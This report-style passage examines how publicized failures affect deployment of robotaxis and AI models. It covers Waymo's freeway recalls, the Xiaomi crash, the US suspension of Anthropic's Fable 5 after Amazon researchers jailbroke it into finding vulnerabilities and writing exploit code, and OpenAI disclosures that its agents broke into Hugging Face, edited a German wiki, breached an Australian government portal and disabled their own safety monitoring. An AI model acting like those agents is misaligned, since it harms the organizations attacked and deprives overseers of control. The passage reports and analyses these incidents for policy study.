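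But GM had known about the losses for years and kept funding Cruise while it was opening in new cities. The suspension took away the growth that justified the spending, and for fourteen months GM paid most of the costs of a robotaxi company that earned almost nothing. The suspension also gave Waymo time to get ahead, which created much of the competition that GM then cited. GM might have closed Cruise eventually anyway, but most plausibly the costs made Cruise vulnerable and the suspension determined when it closed. A more patient owner might have kept it going, as Alphabet has done with Waymo. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

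### Waymo's growth after Cruise

Waymo doesn't regularly publish its fleet size, but the number of cars in each recall is a fair indication, because most recalls covered nearly all of its cars. The table combines these numbers with the company's ride figures.

| Year | Vehicles in a recall | Metropolitan areas with public service | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 444 (February 2024) | 2 | 10,000 (May) |
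| 2024 | 672 (June) | 3 | 150,000 (October) |
| 2025 | 3,067 (December) | 5 | about 290,000 (average for the year) |
| 2026 | 4,488 (November) | 13 or 15 | more than 400,000 (February) |

The weekly average for 2025 is the 15 million rides Hong reports for that year divided by 52. Waymo had provided only about 5 million rides in all earlier years combined. The recall counts are less exact than they look. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles, while Waymo said the same month that it had more than 1,500, because the report covers only vehicles that had run software from before November 2024. The number of areas for 2026 depends on whether neighbouring cities are counted together or separately.

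Cruise had been at least as large as Waymo. Its recall covered 950 vehicles, more than twice as many as Waymo's three months later, although many of Cruise's cars were not carrying passengers. The two recalls together covered about 1,400 vehicles. Waymo alone passed that number in the spring of 2025, so the industry took roughly a year and a half to replace the cars Cruise had withdrawn. Without the suspension, both companies would probably have kept growing, so the real loss was probably larger and lasted longer.

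The market in San Francisco moved to Waymo, which for a time was the only company permitted to charge for driverless rides there. The research company YipitData estimated that by November 2024 Waymo provided 22% of ride-hailing trips within its service area in the city, as many as Lyft. Cruise's absence can explain only part of this growth, because Waymo took most of those trips from cars with human drivers and had been preparing to expand before the crash.

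Regulators briefly treated Waymo with more caution. In February 2024 the Public Utilities Commission put Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula on hold for up to 120 days, but approved it less than two weeks later. This spillover was very small compared with the fourteen months that Cruise lost.

Waymo may also have delayed its own expansion, which is harder to detect. It began testing driverless cars on freeways with its own employees in January 2024 but did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Waymo had just seen Cruise lose its permits and had good reason to wait, but freeway driving is difficult and dangerous enough that it might have waited anyway.

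Waymo had the money to expand. According to Hong, it raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. In February, when it was operating in six metropolitan areas, it said the new money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. By the end of October it was in 15 cities, with 15 more listed as next. It had therefore fallen behind its plan before California acted against it in November, but nobody has shown that failures caused the delay.

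### Waymo's failures on freeways

Waymo's cars began having trouble with construction zones in spring 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In some of these cases the software had not recognized the construction zone, and in others it had prioritized avoiding a different hazard.

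A passenger helped make the May failures public. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the passenger posted a video on X of a car that "blasted through cones" with the police in pursuit, and that Waymo offered the passenger three free rides of up to $40 each. Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8, and updated the software in 3,871 cars between June 16 and 29. The update was meant to make the cars recognize construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards and slow down near them.

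Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, before it had finished the update, but not in the Bay Area. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on July 30 that the cars would be back on freeways there within days. Up to this point, Waymo had decided for itself when to stop and when the repair was good enough.

The repair did not last through the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo's recall documents, which list eight entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, so the danger to road crews had hardly changed. The cars may still have become safer per mile, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a bigger fleet by the autumn,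 but we can't calculate the rate without the number of freeway miles in each period.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions that Waymo's earlier measures had not stopped. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the Interstate 280 incident circulated widely before the public learned of the DMV's decision. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis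 on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV's order became public on November 17, and Waymo announced the same day that it was stopping freeway rides nationwide. The state's decision had this effect without a federal order, even though California had no power over Waymo's cars in other states. Waymo may have stopped the rides elsewhere because the cars run similar software and would make the same mistakes, or because it would have struggled to explain to Texas or Arizona why a car too dangerous for California's freeways was safe on theirs.

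Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that before the pause Waymo had offered freeway rides in only 5 of its 13 operating areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). Rides on ordinary streets continued in all of them. Long trips now take longer, so Waymo may be losing some passengers to companies with human drivers, especially for trips to airports. It has not published figures showing how many.

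On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the update for hand signals on November 6. At the end of November it was still working on a repair for the closed-lane problem, and the only remedy in place for it was keeping the cars off freeways.

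Reports differ on how many vehicles the recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That is also the number in the June recall, so a reporter probably reused the older figure, and 4,488 is more likely to be right.

The DMV has given no date for reopening the freeways to Waymo. Potter writes that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The DMV's condition is much stricter than the one Waymo set itself in June, which was to finish most of the software update.

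### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's repairs have fallen short around school buses as well as on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

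The recall for flooded roads worked differently. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in May that 3,791 Waymo cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. Rivers writes that Waymo first responded much as it had on freeways, by keeping the cars away from places where the failure could occur. Such a restriction works even if the engineers don't fully understand the fault, but it reduces deployment while it lasts.

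These failures are what one would expect of a fragile system. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane cases. But the 95% figure is an average that includes millions of miles without a construction zone, so it is a poor guide to what a car will do near road workers. The California DMV let the cars keep driving where their record was good and barred them from the roads where they kept failing, which is a reasonable way to treat a fragile system. It could have been more precise by allowing freeway rides at times and places without roadworks, but that would have relied on Waymo knowing where the roadworks were, and its failure to know this was part of the problem in Phoenix.

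### Driver assistance in China

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h as it approached roadworks that closed its lane. The system warned of an obstacle and began to brake. The driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h a few seconds after the warning. Xiaomi published this account on April 1, after the victims' relatives had begun asking questions online. Its shares fell more than 5% that day.

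Xiaomi's system was driver assistance, so the driver was responsible for watching the road. The company needed no operating permit that regulators could suspend, so the regulators focused on advertising and software updates instead. On April 16 China's industry ministry met representatives of about 60 carmakers and suppliers. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver-assistance systems, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. It also wanted fewer software updates, and official approval for important ones.

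The ministry had already announced closer supervision of driver assistance and software updates in February, so the crash was not the only reason it acted, but it made the matter urgent. The ministry then drafted mandatory safety standards for driver assistance, and in September Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their highway driver-assistance software.

The crash did not hurt Xiaomi's business for long. Orders reportedly dropped in the weeks afterward, but the company's next model received 289,000 orders within an hour of going on sale in June. Xiaomi delivered more than 410,000 cars in 2025, about three times as many as the year before. Its rivals had little chance to benefit, because the new advertising rules applied to them as well. BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, had announced two months before the crash that it would put driver assistance in nearly all its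 models, and it also had to describe the feature more modestly.

The Chinese rules restricted how companies could describe the technology more than how many cars could carry it. In December 2025 the ministry approved, for specified roads only, the country's first two models with conditional automation, which allows a driver to stop watching the road in certain conditions. The rules may have helped make this possible, because a government that has helped the public distinguish assistance from automation can approve automation without seeming to endorse every advertisement that used the word. But the approvals also fit an industrial policy that predated the crash, so they cannot safely be attributed to the tighter rules.

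### Why failures have more effect on robotaxis than on chatbots

None of these failures stopped the industry for long. In the United States, Uber's crash halted its tests, Cruise's failure moved much of the market to Waymo, and Waymo's failures have so far taken its cars off freeways. The sanctions have become narrower over time. One reason is that Waymo reported its freeway failures and withdrew the cars, while Cruise lost the DMV's trust. Another is that regulators can restrict many functions separately when a company operates in a dozen cities, whereas Uber in 2018 had only a test programme to suspend. Three US cases are too few to show how much each reason contributed.

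Whether a company's failure helps its rivals seems to depend on whether the regulator blames the company or the technology. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit and left Waymo's alone, so passengers who wanted a driverless ride could still use Waymo. China's ministry applied the same rules to every carmaker, and none gained an obvious advantage.

Physical harm helps to explain why regulators acted within days or weeks. A crash happens at a known place and time, often on video, and the injured person may never have agreed to take the risk. Neither Herzberg nor the road workers in California were using the Uber or Waymo service. A police officer who sees a car drive through a line of cones can be sure that it has failed, but with a jailbroken chatbot it is often unclear whether anyone was hurt and, if so, whether the same information would have been available elsewhere.

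The permit requirement also shifts the burden of proof to the company once a restriction is in place. The DMV had to justify its restriction, but Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones before they return to California freeways, and it loses business in the meantime. Companies have generally released chatbots without a permit, so an official who wants to restrict one must usually find a law that applies and show that the company has broken it, while people go on using the product.

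Restrictions on robotaxis are also easier to carry out. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could update 3,871 of them in two weeks without customers having to do anything, and it can keep them off freeways by changing where they may drive. The developer of a hosted chatbot has similar control over its own servers, but it cannot block a dangerous subject as precisely as Waymo can block a road, because a question about viruses may come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

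The Xiaomi case suggests that permits matter more than physical harm alone. Three people died, more than in the Uber and Cruise cases combined, yet Xiaomi kept selling the car and tripled its deliveries that year. China's regulators could change how the company described its system and updated its software, but they had no permit they could suspend to take the cars off the road. Injuries caused by chatbots or AI agents might therefore lead to new rules without slowing their use much, unless governments already required a permit to operate them.

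## Government action after reports about released AI models

In June 2026 US officials wanted Anthropic to take its new model Claude Fable 5 off the market. The immediate trigger was a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic had not needed a permit to release the model, so officials had none to suspend and used export controls instead. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access without government approval, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. Herrera and Nolan write in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

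### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. If those safeguards failed completely, any user of Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5.

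Amazon researchers who tested Fable 5 found a way past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

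An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order restricted access for foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so customers who lost Fable 5 could still use an older one.

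Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also develops its own AI models. A shutdown would hurt the investment and might help Amazon's competing products, so we can't infer its motive from its interests. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than informing on a competitor.

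It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic or officials first. Most accounts begin with Amazon's call to officials, but Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that Jassy spoke with the White House afterwards. In either case, officials had the findings within two days of the launch, so Anthropic had far less than the usual 90 days to repair the flaw.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

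David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also argued a bypass can hardly be minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem as "not a real issue". Digital Today reports that the administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings before it judged the evidence sufficient.

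Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue, and another said it had notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection.

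These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Neither side disputes that Amodei argued against withdrawing the model. It is less certain whether Anthropic also refused to repair it. Anthropic trained a safety classifier against the technique over the following two weeks, so a repair was possible, but hardly within one day. On June 12, the government's demand to fix or withdraw the model therefore amounted to a demand to withdraw it.

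Anthropic has the better published evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was. A jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

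Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. According to CyberScoop, she and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter calling for the model's return. The NSA has not published its reasoning. Officials may have worried more about what somebody else could obtain in a similar way than about what Amazon had obtained, and testing Amazon's examples on weaker models doesn't address that concern.

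### How much the jailbreak report caused

The jailbreak report explains why the government acted on June 12, but not fully why it was so ready to act against Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organization with access to Mythos had, according to the White House, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

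Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, suspected otherwise and pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" in a statement quoted by CyberScoop.

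Without Amazon's report, the government might have imposed controls a few weeks later on other grounds. It might also have taken no action, since Anthropic had already cut off the organization that worried it. The report probably made a real difference, because officials who were inclined to act could then point to a specific danger in a product that anyone could use.

The US government had not taken other models off the market after more serious jailbreaks, such as the universal ones that AISI had found. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the order arrived. An administration official told Axios that other models posed less of a threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. The government's response therefore seems to have depended more on what the model could do without its safeguards, and on how officials regarded the company, than on how badly the safeguards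 had failed.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a similar order in the future might not survive a legal challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

### The terms of the return

The first talks in Washington ended on June 16 without an agreement. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for organizations the government had approved. Officials were evidently willing to accept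 a dangerous ability if they knew who was using it.

Anthropic had to repair Fable 5 first. It worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The 99% figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought this of the old safeguards, the repair did more to end the dispute than to fix an unsafe model.

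Anthropic's promises about later models could affect deployment for longer. The company promised to give the government early access to any new model that advances abilities that matter to national security, along with its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating their severity. Government testing may delay a launch by some weeks, but a sudden withdrawal is worse for customers than a delay, and businesses may be more willing to depend on a model that officials have already examined.

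The order alarmed politicians outside the United States more than the jailbreak did. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. If such customers turn to suppliers in their own countries, American companies will lose more than a few weeks of sales, but total use of AI may not fall.

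### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, including in early June meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the June 26 launch to around 20 companies.

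OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted the limits at the government's request but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". CAISI then ran further tests. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 after making what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

These limits were a response to GPT-5.6's abilities, not to a public demonstration or other known failure of its safeguards. Kundu (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that two White House offices had raised concerns and that officials feared cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

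The Fable 5 case may still have made the limits stricter. OpenAI had expected milder treatment, and the most obvious change since its early June meetings was the suspension of Fable 5. The day after the suspension, an official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

But there are other explanations. On June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, Trump had signed an executive order to set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a release. GPT-5.6 was also close to the level that worried officials. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the model's strongest version scored 73.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview. The government might have asked for a limited launch even if Amazon had never tested Fable 5, so while a spillover is plausible, its size is unknown.

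The White House denies that it restricted OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official says that OpenAI needed no permission and that decisions on the timing of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order does rule out mandatory licensing. Critics cited in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describe the result as an informal licensing system without published criteria or a right of appeal. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best model within a day of rejecting the government's view of a risk, so it had good reason to expect consequences if it refused a request.

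OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks before the launch. OpenAI had learned of them privately, while the model had few or no outside users. Anthropic had also worked with the government and AISI on tests before launching Fable 5, but officials learned of Amazon's finding when the model was already on sale. That timing may help explain why a narrow jailbreak stopped Fable 5 while broader ones did not stop GPT-5.6.

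### How long the delays lasted

The table counts the days between each restriction and the return or wider release of the model.

| Model | Restriction began | Access restored or widened | Days | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 | None |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26, for selected US organizations | 14 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | About 20 organizations at first |

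The figure for Fable 5 is the most reliable, because the model was already public and Anthropic had no plan to withdraw it. Some cloud customers waited slightly longer to regain access. For Mythos 5, 14 days is a minimum, since many foreign partners were still waiting when the selected US organizations regained access.

The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 could be too high or too low. OpenAI had considered a staggered release anyway, so the government may have caused only part of the delay. But if the talks had already held up the launch of the limited version, the full delay was longer. OpenAI also planned to add more companies after the first week, so the restriction eased before it ended.

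None of these figures measures how much use people gave up. During the suspension, Fable 5's customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor, and no published data show how many did. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it now blocked basic biology questions and had tighter limits on programming. The 19-day figure therefore leaves out a smaller but longer-lasting restriction.

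Releases did not obviously slow afterward. On September 7, about two months after the wide release of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI's safety tests of its next major model, Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days after it launched Fable 5 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The suspension took up about 12% of that time.

Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had set a record and beaten the earlier trend. If government testing had added many months to each release, we would expect the best public models to have fallen behind that trend. But faster research could have hidden a delay, and nobody outside the companies knows when they would otherwise have released these models.

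### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Outsiders also influenced OpenAI's decision to disclose its agents' misbehaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated and published its findings on August 26, alongside reports from two independent research groups (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not mention that its agents had also taken over a German programming wiki. Reuters reported that incident in early September, and researchers documented more than 15,000 edits going back to mid-May.

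Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that the incident had been "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI also said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. On September 16 it published six more, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This is good evidence that publicity changed a developer's behaviour, because OpenAI promised the standards within days of the Reuters report and referred to the undisclosed incident when it did so.

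On October 6, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that, according to Altman, none of the incidents OpenAI had yet to disclose was as severe as those already public. Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

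### Official reactions to OpenAI's incidents

Australia's reaction has the clearest connection to a disclosure. In June an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance, but the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not have reacted without learning of the breach, but the delay of about three months also contributed to the reaction by giving the government a separate grievance.

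In mid-October, around the time of OpenAI's latest disclosures, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The October disclosures could not have caused the inquiry, because it had begun in the summer. The Hugging Face breach might have caused it, if the inquiry began after July. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as well, which suggests that it was not simply punishing OpenAI for being open.

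The FTC inquiry could eventually affect deployment. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. So far there is no sign that either company has withdrawn a product because of the inquiry.

On September 29, 13 days after OpenAI published its six incidents, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump. The White House, which now calls all AI "Super Intelligence," named them the Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

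OpenAI's incidents may have made it harder for companies to refuse outside auditors. However, the White House had been negotiating with AI companies over testing new models since at least June, and leading executives had called for a slowdown in September. Thirteen days is also a short time to draft commitments and persuade rival companies to sign them. The incidents published in October came too late to influence the accord, although they may have affected the deadlines that followed.

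OpenAI gave agents to more people despite all of this. In September it launched personal agents called Dots for customers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts that users connect, so OpenAI also increased the amount of work its agents could do unsupervised. The December expansion came four weeks before the deadline for hiring auditors.

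We can conclude only that the disclosures and the official reactions to them were not enough to prevent the wider release of Dots. The sequence does not show that the disclosures helped Dots spread, because OpenAI was competing with a similar product from Meta and had a reason to expand access regardless of what it published. Without the incidents, OpenAI might have opened Dots to cheaper plans sooner, or it might have waited the same three months for enough computing power.

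### Why Fable 5 went offline and OpenAI's products did not

Only Anthropic had to withdraw a product, although OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems and nobody had publicly shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak caused any harm. One possible reason is that OpenAI mostly reported incidents months after they happened, when officials no longer had anything to stop. By contrast, Amazon's jailbreak still worked when the government heard of it, and the model was open to the public.

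A later disclosure is evidence that timing is not the whole explanation. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation for this. Officials could therefore consider recent, unexplained failures, but OpenAI still opened Dots to more customers six weeks later.

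The law probably mattered more. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover OpenAI's incidents. Officials could present the danger of Fable 5 as foreigners gaining access to a cyberweapon, which allowed them to use export controls. Those controls would be much harder to apply to an agent that edits a German wiki without permission, even though the agent has already done some damage.

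## How rivals respond to a demonstrated flaw

People who worry that publicizing fragility will backfire expect rivals to speed up when one company has a setback. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's competitors could try to win its customers or delay their own launches for fear of a similar order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more slowly than planned, but it did so at the government's request.

### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

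When a company's product is shown to have a flaw, a rival can take its customers, as Waymo did in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits. This works only if buyers think the rival's product lacks the flaw and the rival has something ready to sell, so a company that needs another year of development gains little.

Rivals may also learn that customers tolerate flawed products. Suppose a company is holding back a chatbot because it invents facts. If a competitor releases a chatbot with the same fault and gains millions of users, the company learns that it is losing customers by waiting. It can learn this only after seeing how the public reacts.

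Companies that expect a scandal to bring new rules may try to launch before the rules apply. The EU's AI Act gave developers an unusually clear reason to do so. Developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while those with later models had to comply at once. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, five days too late for the extension. If it had valued the extra two years highly, it would probably have launched a week earlier. But the EU could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so the extension may have been worth too little to show whether companies rush to launch before new rules.

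Finally, demonstrating a flaw can also reveal a powerful capability. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public learned that OpenAI had lost control of them, and rivals learned that agents could carry out a difficult cyberattack. A rival might hurry to match that ability. KataGo's defeats gave nobody a similar reason to hurry.

Rivals also have good reasons to become more cautious. They often have the same flaw, and the experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest that the public may distrust their products too. Regulators may restrict everyone, as China's ministry did after the Xiaomi crash. Large companies also have established businesses to protect. The newsletter hi, tech. quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Google and Meta had "a lot to lose" by releasing systems that make things up. Publicity can also give rivals a common minimum to meet.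 FAR.AI launched the ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* alongside a proposed standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of when competitors in a technology race will sacrifice safety for speed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

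| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works safely | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works safely | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, the model predicts it will choose a safety level equal to half that capability. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.75, wins, and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival is only 0.3 behind. It chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster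 rises to 70%. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, it could not catch up even with no precautions, and the stronger team would choose full safety.

Publishing capabilities is therefore dangerous when the teams are close and helpful when they are far apart. The table gives the average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of teams, calculated from the safety levels the model predicts.

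| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Ignorance of capability is the safest condition in all three columns. Publishing everyone's capability is less safe than keeping it private in the first two columns, but safer in the last, where skill matters less.

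Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with almost the same payoffs, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 77% chance if m is 6, and a 98% chance if m is 20. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both sides remain careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when m is high. In their main illustration, the switch occurs at m = 6.

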